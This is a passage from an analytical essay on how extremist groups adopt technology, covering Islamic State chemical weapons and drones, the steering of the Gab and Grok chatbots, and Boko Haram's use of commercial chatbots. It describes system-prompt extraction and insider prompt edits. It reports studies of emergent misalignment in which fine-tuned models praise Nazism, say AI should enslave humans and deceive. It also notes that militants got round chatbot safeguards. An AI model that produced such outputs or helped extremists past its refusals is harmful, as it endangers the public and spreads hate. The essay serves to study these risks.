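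The Islamic State developed at least eight toxic substances and turned two of them into weapons, or three according to UN News. The most serious was sulphur mustard, the "mustard gas" of the First World War. The group first used it about thirteen months after declaring the caliphate. Strack (2017), in *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts*, calls the group's mustard low-grade and says that making it takes no great expertise. He found no public evidence that the group ever produced sarin or another nerve agent.

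The best-documented attack came in March 2016, when the group fired 42 projectiles at the Iraqi town of Taza Khurmatu. At least 27 contained mustard agent. Two children died and thousands of people sought treatment. Ordinary car bombs often kill far more people. A Pentagon official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Iraqi Forces Take Chemical Weapons Site* (2017) said the group used mustard mainly to irritate the skin and scare people.

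Nobody knows how many attacks there were. The UN team counted at least 13, with unconfirmed reports of 35 more. Strack counted at least 76, including many unverified reports from local news and social media. In *Islamic State Chemical Weapons*, Binder, Quigley and Tinsley (2018) counted about 37 attacks and a handful of confirmed deaths, but they warn that most of the data is unreliable, especially for chlorine.

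The UN team's leader called this the most sophisticated programme any non-state group had developed. That seems a fair description of the organisation, but Aum had made a deadlier agent with a smaller staff and no university. Several of the Islamic State's specialists had reportedly worked in Saddam Hussein's chemical programme, though Strack suspects they were fairly junior. As at Aum, a large staff apparently couldn't make up for the lack of a few people with the right training.

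The group also had to work under air attack, which Aum never did. In February 2016, US forces captured Suleiman Daoud al-Bakkar, a leading figure in the programme. They interrogated him for about a month, and his information led directly to several air strikes. Strack, writing in October 2017, found no further chemical attacks in Iraq or Syria after the group lost Mosul that summer.

It's less clear how much the group's leaders cared about chemical weapons. Binder, Quigley and Tinsley surveyed more than 80 issues of its magazines, which celebrated even small military operations. The issues that came out within about a week of sixteen chemical attacks didn't mention chemicals. The researchers suggest that the programme may have been a low priority, or the pet project of a few members. The UN findings, published five years later, make that harder to believe, because they show that the group's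 leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, authorised the weapons, approved bonuses for the soldiers who used them and personally ordered the attack on Taza Khurmatu. He evidently wanted chemical weapons, even if his propagandists didn't think the results were worth publicising.

The Islamic State found it even harder to teach supporters abroad to make chemical weapons. In July 2017, Australian police arrested two brothers in Sydney who had been trying to make a poison gas device on instructions from an Islamic State controller in Syria. Police said the brothers were still "a mile and a half away" from a working device.

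### Drones from ordinary shops

The Islamic State bought small commercial drones, of the kind that hobbyists fly, and altered them to drop explosives, according to *The Islamic State and Drones* (Rassler, 2018), a study for the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point. The study cites an earlier assessment that the alterations were simple enough for a "sophisticated high schooler".

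Two Bangladeshi brothers, Siful Haque Sujan and Ataul Haque Sobuj, did much of the buying through technology companies they had set up in Britain, Bangladesh and Spain. On one day in March 2015, Sujan placed twelve orders with one company for the same batch of drone parts. The orders cost more than $16,000, and he had them sent to a Turkish town about an hour's drive from territory the Islamic State held. The purchases appear to have been legal. Rassler traces the group's drones and parts to at least sixteen companies in at least seven countries.

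The authorities were slow to stop the brothers. A drone strike killed Sujan in December 2015, and police in Britain and Bangladesh arrested several of his associates within days. Sobuj then carried on through a new company in Spain until police arrested him in September 2017. By then, the Islamic State's most effective months of drone use had passed.

The drone programme was as bureaucratic as the chemical one. The Combating Terrorism Center's *CTC Perspectives Examines New Documents on Islamic State Drone Program* introduces 21 internal documents from Mosul on how the group managed its drones. They include forms from 2015 with pre-flight and post-flight checklists, so Rassler thinks careful planning began at least a year before the bombing campaign. Financial records show spending of "thousands of dollars a month" on drone equipment. Those records may be incomplete, but the programme would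 be cheap even at several times that amount.

In October 2016, a bomb hidden in an Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish soldiers. By the following spring, the group was carrying out 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month, so a single month's bombings could match the number of chemical attacks Strack counted over three years. General Raymond Thomas, who commanded US special operations forces, recalled a day when about 70 drones flew over the Iraqi advance on Mosul and nearly stopped it.

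The drones weren't especially deadly either. Military officials believed the drones had killed more than a dozen people, although a surgeon in Mosul estimated that his hospital alone was treating at least ten drone casualties a day. Like gas, they made soldiers stop and take cover, but they were much cheaper and didn't require specialist staff. Strack thinks they partly replaced chemical weapons for this reason. They didn't save the caliphate, and by September 2017 reported sightings had fallen to seven for the month.

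### When groups build their own technology

Other groups' records complicate the pattern in these two programmes, which suggest that violent groups are good at adapting products and bad at developing difficult technology. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, published six case studies of ambitious engineering by non-state actors. They cover Aum's weapons, A.Q. Khan's nuclear smuggling network, the Provisional IRA's mortars, Hamas's tunnels, a radio network that the Zetas cartel built across Mexico, and the submarines of the Colombian guerrilla movement FARC.

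FARC's drug-smuggling submarines are the best counterexample. Jacome (2016) describes how FARC started with disposable speedboats and, as the authorities got better at detecting them, went through a series of designs until it had reusable vessels that could travel fully underwater with more than ten tons of cargo. Ackerman (2016) compares all six cases and credits at least some of these groups with "genuinely impressive feats of engineering", but notes that success is far from guaranteed.

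He also suggests that groups are most likely to attempt this when their situation changes, their existing technology is no longer good enough and they can't get what they need from anyone else. FARC had to build submarines because nobody would sell it any. The Islamic State also fits the pattern, since it could buy drones but not mustard gas.

Ackerman expects the most successful groups to take risks, commit a lot of resources for a long time, have a specialised research unit in a fairly safe place, persist after setbacks, and have the necessary expertise or easy access to it. The Islamic State had most of these qualities and still produced a poor chemical weapon. Its weak points were expertise and, once the air strikes began, a safe place to work. Ackerman presents his findings as hypotheses, and we can't work out how often such attempts succeed from six cases of groups that tried something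 ambitious.

FARC could also develop its submarines in stages, unlike the Islamic State with its chemical weapons. Smugglers can use a boat long before it has been developed into a submarine, and each voyage tests the design. Groups seem to manage hard engineering better when they can do it in small steps that pay for themselves.

### How far drones have spread

Many other armed groups now use drones. *What's driving conflict today* (2025), by ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, counts 469 non-state groups that had used drones in an attack at least once in the previous five years. Of these, 58 first did so in 2025. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026 Briefing* (2026) counts 565 groups between 2018 and 2025, but that total includes state militaries.

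Drone attacks can increase very suddenly. ACLED recorded one in Colombia in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026), but the defence ministry counted 333 in 2025. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports that separatists and an al-Qaeda affiliate in Mali used attack drones in a joint assault on the army and its Russian allies. Their videos look much like those from Ukraine, and today's insurgents may have learned more from that war than from the Islamic State.

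Drone use has also spread unevenly. Horsey, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones*, place more than 90 percent of drone attacks by non-state groups in the Middle East and North Africa. Even the Islamic State's own West African branch was slow to adopt drones, although they were cheap and the parent group's use of them was well known. The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) cites only sixteen drone incidents involving the branch since 2014, ten of them attacks.

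### What this predicts for AI

If Ackerman is right, extremist groups have little reason to train their own models while they can download good ones or open an account with an AI service. We should expect them to add AI to work they already do, with small changes of their own. Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* describes this kind of use in Nigeria, where AI has made existing tactics more efficient without creating new kinds of violence. Colombia's figures suggest that a group's lack of interest one year is weak evidence about its interest the next year.

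Drones are a weaker comparison for an AI that has a group's goals as its own, because a drone, like Aum's sarin, needs no goals. Nobody sells a model that reliably pursues the end of the world, so a sect that wanted one would have to do some of the development itself. The Islamic State's chemical programme is therefore the more relevant precedent. This suggests that many groups will have AI tools long before any group has an AI that shares its goals.

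Controlling the supply of AI models would also differ from controlling the supply of drones. Investigators in Iraq traced nine captured drones to the shops and websites that had sold them. A downloaded model doesn't go through customs, and a copy may not be traceable to a buyer. But a provider can cut off access to a hosted model more easily than anyone could stop the use of a drone in Mosul.

The biggest weakness is that the Islamic State could adapt commercial drones for years and still have only small aircraft with small bombs. AI models keep improving at their developers' expense, and they can already do some of the skilled work that groups have struggled to find people for. If a model on the market could do most of a research team's job, a group that was only good at adapting products might be able to develop difficult technology.

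## Arya and Grok: chatbots tuned to a political outlook

Getting a chatbot to express different opinions is one of the easiest ways to adapt an AI model. Gab, a far-right social network, did it with a page of instructions. Elon Musk's company xAI tried it with a frontier model and had much more trouble. Both cases are relevant to the last of the five conditions, getting a group's aim into a capable system, because a chatbot can at least talk as though it shared its owner's beliefs.

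### The instructions behind Arya

Andrew Torba founded Gab in 2016, and it became popular with conspiracy theorists, Christian nationalists and far-right extremists. In January 2023 he complained that every language model he had worked with was "skewed with a liberal/globalist/talmudic/satanic worldview", as Koblentz-Stenzler reported in *Navigating Far-Right Extremism in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He also called on fellow Christians to enter the "AI arms race", according to Thalen's *'Based AI'*.

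Gab opened its chatbot service a year later. By February 2024, it had 91 characters, including Adolf Hitler, Donald Trump and Ted Kaczynski, according to WIRED. The default character, Arya, got its opinions at least partly from its system prompt. In April 2024, a forum user called mozz got the chatbot to print the whole prompt. It begins by describing Arya as "uncensored, unbiased, and impartial" and tells it to present multiple viewpoints on any topic. It then requires Arya to hold that the Holocaust narrative is exaggerated, that climate change is a scam, that the 2020 election was rigged, and that the "great replacement", a conspiracy theory that white populations are being deliberately replaced, is a valid phenomenon. The prompt also forbids refusals and words like "however".

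This text is probably genuine, although chatbots sometimes invent things when people ask about their instructions. WIRED had obtained much the same list two months earlier, and Arya's answers matched it. For example, Arya called climate change a scam when asked whether it was real.

Nobody has established which model Gab was using. The prompt includes the sentence "You are not a GPT-4 architecture", so Arya may have tended to identify itself as OpenAI's model. That may have been correct, or Arya may have picked up the habit from text that ChatGPT had written. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate's *Gab AI* says that the model learned from posts on Gab, but also says that there is no public information about its training. Torba calls Arya "our own model", which is too vague to settle the question.

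Some of Gab's other characters were left-wing and criticized Torba, their creator. Dakota called his views "reprehensible", and Far-Left Helen said he belonged to a movement that promotes hate speech and bigotry. If the same model was behind all 91 characters, which seems likely, the model itself was no more aligned with Torba's politics than with Helen's.

Another fringe site, 8kun, used the harder method of training an AI on the site's own content. WIRED found the results practically incoherent, and the owner expected the training to take about a year. Gab got what it wanted much sooner by giving its chatbot written instructions.

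In July 2025, Gab let users of X, Musk's social network, tag its chatbot Arya in a post and get a public reply. Blue Square Alliance Against Hate counted 92,000 posts tagging Arya in the first few weeks and more than 56,000 replies from it. Those replies appeared on people's screens over 9 million times. About a quarter of Arya's posts concerned antisemitism, Jewish culture or Israel. The audience was sizable, but users had tagged Grok, xAI's chatbot, in more than 44 million posts since March. We don't know whether Arya changed anyone's mind. Torba had earlier told WIRED that his service was gaining 100,000 users a week, but when asked for evidence, he cited only his position as CEO.

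Gab wanted to spread its views, and a system prompt was enough for that. Gab met the five conditions for a propaganda tool without solving any difficult technical problem.

### A right-wing model for $300

Fine-tuning a model's weights doesn't have to cost much. David Rozado, an academic at Otago Polytechnic in New Zealand, demonstrated this in early 2023. He trained Davinci, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, to favour traditional families, Christian morality, low taxes and small government. He "half-jokingly" named the result RightWingGPT, and Marginal Revolution's *RightWingGPT* (2023) quotes his description of it.

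The training data included 354 answers to questions from eleven political orientation tests and 489 longer answers, according to a passage by Rozado quoted in *The Crazy Years*, a forum thread. A press report reposted on Slashdot put the total at about 5,000 examples. A brief from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, put the computing cost at $300 and reported that the model consistently gave right-leaning answers to political questions. The $300 excludes Rozado's time and the far larger sum that OpenAI had spent training the original model. Because some of the training examples came from political tests, a high score on such a test would be weak evidence that the model had changed in any other way.

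Rozado wanted to show how easily someone could tilt a model, not to serve an extremist cause, and he later built a left-wing version and a "depolarizing" one. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (2024) describes a similar method, in which researchers showed a model pairs of answers, one from the left and one from the right, and trained it to prefer one side. The method worked in both directions.

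In 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned an open model on posts from the politics section of the message board 4chan and called it GPT-4chan. Koblentz-Stenzler found far-right users sharing it widely because it was easy to use and had no guardrails. GNET (2023) describes how 4chan users altered Meta's LLaMA model to make racist and political caricatures, including a Black woman who fetishised white men and "Antifa Patty", a vegan obsessed with TikTok who called most things racist. They wanted these bots to impersonate people they despised rather than express their own beliefs, but the same technique works equally well for both.

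Extremists have also used other people's models. 404 Media's *Founder of Neo-Nazi Group the Base Instructs Followers to Use 'Uncensored' AI* reports that Rinaldo Nazzaro recommended a company's existing model to his followers. He chose an existing product, as the Islamic State did when it used commercial drones. His posts got little engagement, and 404 Media had no evidence of what his followers did with the model.

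Many of the far-right users in Koblentz-Stenzler's study think that any sufficiently advanced AI will become a white supremacist if developers leave it alone. They call this Tay's Law, after a Microsoft chatbot that began denying the Holocaust within hours of its release in 2016, once 4chan users had flooded it with offensive material. Tay's Law is close to the opposite of the orthogonality thesis. Arya fits Tay's Law poorly, because Gab had to spell out the beliefs one by one and forbid the model to qualify them.

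Torba could reply that developers had already pushed the underlying model to the left, and there is some support for that. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave eleven political tests to 24 conversational models, and most answered from left of centre. He didn't find the same lean in models that hadn't yet been fine-tuned into assistants, but those models often answered incoherently, so their answers are little guide to the views an "uncensored" AI would express.

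### What Musk wanted and what Grok did

xAI is a commercial company and not an extremist group. It sells subscriptions to the general public, and it has customers and a reputation to lose. It matters here because Musk had strong views about how his chatbot should talk, and he could afford engineers and computers that Gab couldn't. His case therefore tests how much an owner's wishes achieve when money is not the obstacle.

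Musk presented Grok as an alternative to chatbots he considered left-leaning. Yet when Rozado tested an early version, it came out left of centre like most of the others, The Decoder reported. Musk had paid for something different and still got a fairly ordinary chatbot, presumably because xAI had trained it on much the same text and in much the same way as its competitors.

The first known attempts to steer Grok through its instructions were clumsy. In February 2025, users discovered that its prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer blamed a new employee, said that Musk hadn't been involved, and reversed the change, according to Czopek (2025), who reviewed Grok's failures for the fact-checking site PolitiFact.

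In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball, animals and taxes. xAI said on 15 May that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt. It promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* cites two computer scientists who also suspected that the prompt had been edited, because that is the quickest way to change a chatbot's output if you don't care about side effects.

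The edit gave its author only partial control, because it made Grok bring up white genocide without removing what the model had learned about it. In the reply about baseball, Grok raised the subject and then added that South African courts had called the idea "imagined".

In the same month, Grok posted that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. News reports attributed the post to a programming error and a rogue employee, but the explanation Futurism quoted came from Grok itself, which had no inside information about what had happened at xAI.

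The worst incident came in July. Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and he had asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train it on. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI changed the system prompt, instructing Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". At first the effect was partisan. Fortune (2025) reported a user's claim that Grok had said electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and had cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

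On 8 July, Grok made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with "anti-white hate", it named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI took it offline for a while and deleted the posts, and by that evening Grok was condemning Nazism "unequivocally". Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please.

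That may well be part of it, as a troll account had provoked the exchange. But the new instructions hadn't mentioned Hitler or Jews, so the model's output was much worse than anything in them. We can't tell how much of this came from the prompt, because Musk had announced other improvements to Grok at the same time and the model had learned partly from posts on X. Torba called the posts "glorious" and "true", according to the Antisemitism Research Center, and told Gab's users in an email that what had been a brief bug in Grok was a "foundational feature" of Arya.

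xAI reversed each of these changes within days, because praise for Hitler drives away ordinary customers. Gab, which has few such customers to lose, advertised the same kind of output.

The February and May edits also show that one insider with access to a system prompt can do a lot of damage without stealing anything, by changing what a chatbot tells millions of people. Users noticed the May edit quickly because Grok brought up South Africa in conversations about baseball. An edit that affected only relevant conversations might have lasted much longer.

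### Grok after the reversals

In a later Grok 4 system prompt, printed in *Don't Change My View* (2025), xAI asks for a "truth-seeking, non-partisan viewpoint" on subjective political questions. It also tells the model to reject "inappropriate or vulgar" posts by earlier versions of Grok, and to represent the identity it already knows even when search results about Grok suggest another. xAI evidently worried that Grok would treat what it read about MechaHitler as a description of itself.

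Grok now seems to lean further right than its competitors. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) tested eight models in 20 role-play scenarios on subjects such as labour unions and free healthcare. Three AI judges scored the responses from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Grok averaged −7.8, while the other seven models' averages ranged from about 25 to 39. Grok's scores varied so much between scenarios that its average wasn't significantly different from zero.

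But when Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a deliberately balanced response, it scored 15.5, so that is a better centre for the scale than zero. Grok is about 23 points to the right of it, and Llama, the most liberal model, is about 23 points to the left. Grok may therefore be no more partisan than some of its rivals, though I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers, since they depend on a single balanced response.

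xAI has also used its model to write an encyclopedia, Grokipedia. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared its biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. For Democrats this was true only about half the time, and the biographies of the most liberal politicians actually moved further left. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates differences instead of favouring one party.

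They also checked whether Grokipedia described Republicans more favorably in races where Musk's political committee had spent money, and found no extra bias. If Grokipedia had been serving Musk's political interests, those races are one of the first places we would expect to see it.

### How far a new outlook spreads

A group that wants an AI to hold its beliefs needs the AI to apply them even to questions the group didn't anticipate. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested how well prompts and fine-tuning achieve this.

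Researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 questions about economics. They trained one version on right-leaning answers and another on left-leaning ones, all written in dry academic prose that didn't mention parties or politicians. They then asked both versions about unrelated subjects such as criminal justice, the environment and holidays. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first version's answers moved an average of 0.19 to the right, and the second's moved 0.17 to the left. The model's mathematical ability hardly changed.

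For comparison, they put five of the training examples into the prompt of an unaltered model. This produced most of the same shift on economics but much less on other subjects, especially for the right-leaning version. Just telling the model to be a free-market economist changed its tone a lot but shifted its underlying ideology less coherently. Gab's approach is similar, which may explain why its prompt needed a separate sentence for each belief.

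So fine-tuning has a larger effect than prompting, but the direction of that effect is hard to control. The right-leaning economics model also gave more extreme answers to questions designed to draw out hard-left views. Its extremity score rose from 0.11 to 0.31, close to the left-leaning model's 0.37. Even the "balanced" economics data moved the model slightly to the right.

Some of the change was also shallow. Graham and colleagues asked the models to choose between physical directions, such as turning left or right at a fork, or stirring clockwise or anticlockwise. The original model chose the right-hand option 47 percent of the time, the right-leaning one 54 percent and the left-leaning one 42 percent. These choices have no political content. The training seems to have strengthened a cluster of associated words and attitudes, some of them connected only because "left" and "right" are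 both political and physical terms.

The effects were weaker in other tests. Google's open-weight Gemma 3 shifted in the same directions but by less. When the training also included ordinary assistant data, the right-leaning version shifted significantly in only two of ten subject areas. On a separate public survey of opinions, both models moved only a few hundredths of a point.

### Side effects nobody asked for

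Narrow training can also change a model's behaviour in ways its trainers did not intend. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws without any warning about them. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to produce praise for Nazi ideology, claims that AI should enslave humans and advice to have an unsatisfactory husband killed. It gave such answers 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent.

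The researchers call this emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when they trained the model on secure code, or when the user in the examples explicitly asked for insecure code, perhaps for a class. They therefore suspect that the model responds to the apparent intentions behind the examples. An assistant that gives people insecure code without telling them resembles a malicious character, and the training may strengthen that character in general.

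Later work has confirmed the effect and made it look less common. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o and then tried twelve open models. Only two, both with more than 200 billion weights, showed it consistently. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that the original team picked its eight main questions because they produced interesting answers. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6 percent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found the effect in all four model families studied, which is consistent with Schreiber and Goldstein's result because the two open models it tested were also very large.

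Researchers disagree about whether trainers can avoid this misalignment. Betley and colleagues thought stopping the training early was unlikely to help, because the misbehaviour and the coding skill seemed too closely connected. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the skill usually came first. In five of the seven training runs that produced misalignment, they could have stopped in time and kept at least 90 percent of the skill. But stopping in time requires someone to keep testing for problems during training, and an inexperienced team working for an impatient leader might not do that.

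Testing can also miss the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that models trained on a mix of insecure code and harmless data looked fine in standard tests but misbehaved when the prompt mentioned coding. A sect that fine-tuned a model on its scriptures might therefore get a character that nobody intended and that appears only in certain conversations. This would be a small-scale version of the accident Torres described, in which a group ends up with an AI whose goal it didn't choose, though it's doubtful whether these models have goals at all.

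### Voicing a view and pursuing a goal

An AI system with a goal would choose its actions to advance that goal, try another way when one failed, and keep going when the conversation moved on. A chatbot can express an opinion without doing any of this. Arya can deny the Holocaust in thousands of replies without doing anything between those replies to persuade people.

Nothing in these cases suggests that Arya or Grok has a goal of its own. Arya's opinions matched a list that Gab could quickly edit, and Gab's other characters contradicted those opinions. Grok praised Hitler and condemned Nazism on the same day, while a committed fanatic doesn't usually abandon a belief so quickly, even under pressure.

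Language models also adjust their opinions to the person they are talking to. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models and found that their positions shifted by an average of 1.14 points on a five-point scale depending on which side the question assumed was right. Telling a model about the user's ideology had a similar effect. A sect's chatbot might therefore agree with the leader mainly because the leader is asking.

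The models with emergent misalignment are harder to dismiss, since their behaviour changed across many tasks without a prompt telling them what to think. They were also more willing to deceive. But Betley and colleagues describe this behaviour as diffuse and "non-goal-directed", which seems right, since advising a bored user to take old medicines and admiring Nazis serve no common goal. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that some questions draw out much more of the misbehaviour than others.

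These experiments can't rule out a hidden goal. Most of them score single answers to short questions, so they would probably miss a plan that took weeks. A model can also pursue a goal it didn't learn in training. The maker of ChaosGPT hoped that an AI agent, which can use tools and take many steps by itself, would work towards whatever aim its instructions contained. Gab could have given Arya a task instead of a list of beliefs, but the goal would still have been Gab's, and a different prompt would have replaced it.

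To give a model a lasting goal, a group would probably have to train it on long tasks and reward it for results, a method called reinforcement learning. Rozado only gave models examples to imitate, as did Graham and colleagues. Reinforcement learning works best when somebody can measure success, as with a program that either runs or crashes, and it's hard to see how a sect would measure a model's progress towards Armageddon.

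## Boko Haram: using other companies' models

A group that only wants help with its work can use the same chatbots as everyone else, and doesn't need to give a model a lasting goal. Boko Haram, a jihadist movement that has fought the Nigerian state since 2009, used chatbots earlier and more thoroughly than most researchers had realised. The conflict has killed about 43,000 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The movement has split into two rival factions: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which belongs to the Islamic State's network, and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS).

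Nearly all the detailed evidence comes from one study, *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, which Antonia Juelich published through the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy in July 2026. The title is a quote from a former commander.

### Who the witnesses were

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. In France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), she says that even after almost a decade of working on the movement, she had to build a lot of trust before people would talk. Earlier researchers mostly relied on what jihadists posted online. Those posts would make AI look like a propaganda tool, because groups publish their propaganda but not their questions about practical problems such as jammed guns.

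The witnesses included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024, ADF Magazine reports. Juelich (2026), in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, dates her interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026. But the study covers AI use in 2023 and 2024, and only one witness could speak about 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. AI companies have released much stronger models since then, and their safeguards may have changed.

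Former members of a violent movement aren't ideal witnesses. They were recalling events from a year or more earlier, and they may have wanted to seem important or to please the interviewer. But Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find.

One of the study's stories can be only partly checked. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, trenches had stopped an ISWAP motorcycle attack on a military base. The attackers had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film, so they asked a chatbot how to do it and then practised. Eighteen fighters reportedly died in training and eight learned the jump. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1624* (2026) tentatively matches the next attack to an assault on Kukawa in November 2024, because a Nigerian news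 report from the time describes fighters on motorcycles crossing trenches there. That report doesn't mention AI, and it seems to celebrate the army's victory. So there is some independent evidence for the jump but none for the chatbot's part in it, and the attack apparently failed.

Juelich says her study doesn't measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities or claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. ASIS International quotes a stronger claim from the report, that several AI improvements together "enabled complex operations" that no single improvement could have. It is safer to rely on her disclaimer, because we can't learn from interviews what the same commanders would have managed without a chatbot.

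### How both factions organised their AI

From about 2023, Islamic State operatives from abroad repeatedly trained ISWAP members to use AI chatbots. One session brought together 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. A former commander quoted in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) recalled dozens of members around a big screen, listening to trainers they called "the white guys", and seeing OpenAI's logo for the first time. The trainers also supplied laptops and helped set up accounts. Former JAS members said their faction got its training through different jihadist contacts.

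Both factions then set up dedicated AI units of five to 20 people. The New Humanitarian's *Nigerian jihadists turn to AI* reports that the factions chose trusted people from senior operational and technical jobs, including bomb-makers, gun specialists and engineers. The units questioned the chatbots, turned the answers into advice for the chain of command and trained other commanders. They also managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms, with help from Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria. Former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek as platforms the units used.

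Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use these models themselves. They sent questions to a commander or the AI unit and got an answer back. According to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026), leaders restricted access to keep oversight. That makes sense for a movement that demands obedience, since a chatbot on every phone would give fighters a second source of advice. One careless question might also expose the whole group.

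The units asked AI about captured equipment, faulty weapons, explosives, tactics, logistics and secure communication, and used it to review past attacks. One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that it sometimes makes sense to send only 20. Trained users sometimes got round the safeguards against the more dangerous requests.

Boko Haram's factions matched expertise to the task better than Aum Shinrikyo did, since they had bomb-makers asking about bombs, while Aum gave its bacteria to a virologist. ISWAP also adopted AI surprisingly quickly, given how slow it was to take up the Islamic State's drones. One likely reason is that AI came with instructors. Another is that a subscription, unlike a drone, doesn't have to be transported across a border.

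Former members were enthusiastic about AI and described it as a helpful tool for a war they were already fighting. Some said the group had previously considered mass-casualty weapons, but its use of AI stayed conventional, and nobody is reported to have wanted an AI that shared the group's beliefs.

### No sign of a model of their own

No published account of the study mentions an attempt to train a model from scratch or fine-tune an existing one. The models that Small Wars Journal names are all commercial products, though its statement that "AI research and development" matters for terrorist innovation might suggest something more ambitious.

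Juelich's witnesses mentioned no model of the group's own. This is fairly good evidence that neither faction had one, because the witnesses described the AI units in detail, including who paid for the accounts, and would probably have mentioned such a model. It is weaker evidence about the Islamic State as a whole. Its operatives abroad could have been altering models without telling commanders in Nigeria, though if they had a better tool than ChatGPT, it is odd that they taught people to use ChatGPT.

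Terrorism researchers expect the same pattern elsewhere. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that terrorist organisations will rely overwhelmingly on commercial and open-source tools rather than frontier systems they develop themselves.

### Why subscribe instead of building

The obvious reason to use another company's model is price. ChatGPT's standard subscription cost $20 a month in 2024, so 20 accounts would have cost a unit of 20 people less than $5,000 a year. The developer had already paid for the research, chips and electricity. Some extremists find even $20 a month too expensive. DW reports that two researchers at Moonshot, an organisation that fights online threats, saw supporters of extremist groups sharing the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

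Subscribing also removes most of the need for skilled staff. A group that trains its own model has to recruit engineers, keep them for years and believe them when they report problems. Boko Haram needed only a few people who could type good questions and judge the answers, and a visiting trainer could teach much of that in a room with a projector. Subscribers also get better models without any effort. A group that kept paying for its subscriptions would now have the latest model, which would make one it had trained itself in 2024 look poor.

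A movement like Boko Haram would gain little from the extra trouble. It might get a model that never refused requests and sounded like a believer. But an engineer asking how to repair a captured vehicle needs a correct answer, and religious language wouldn't make the answer more accurate.

Subscribing makes two of the five conditions, money and skill, easy to meet. It gives a group the most capable models on sale, but it leaves half of the last condition unmet because it doesn't build the group's aim into the model. Subscriptions would therefore not be enough for a group that wanted an AI to carry on its apocalyptic mission after its leader's death.

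### What a subscriber gives up

Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that a subscriber depends on the developer, which keeps control of the model and can monitor how each customer uses it. Adam Hadley runs Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit that counters terrorist activity online.

Refusals are the most visible drawback of using another company's model, but the loss of secrecy is probably more serious. A unit that asks how to cross the trenches around a particular base reveals its next attack to a foreign company. Payments and account details might also lead investigators to the contacts abroad who arranged them. OpenAI told the Washington Examiner (*How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence*, 2026) that when it detects misuse, it can disable accounts, block related ones and work with law enforcement.

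The group's use of AI is hard to detect because many of its questions, such as those about motorcycle stunts, would look harmless on their own. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that AI companies may notice suspicious behaviour, intelligence agencies may hold classified reports and researchers may have interviews, but nobody has a secure way to combine this information. She has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could do so. If the centre worked, a paid account could become a serious liability for a terrorist group.

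The risk seems to have been tolerable at the time of the study. Former members described refusals as manageable, and they could turn to another account or company. They had six companies to choose from, so losing access to one was an inconvenience. Juelich concludes that "we are only as strong as the weakest one".

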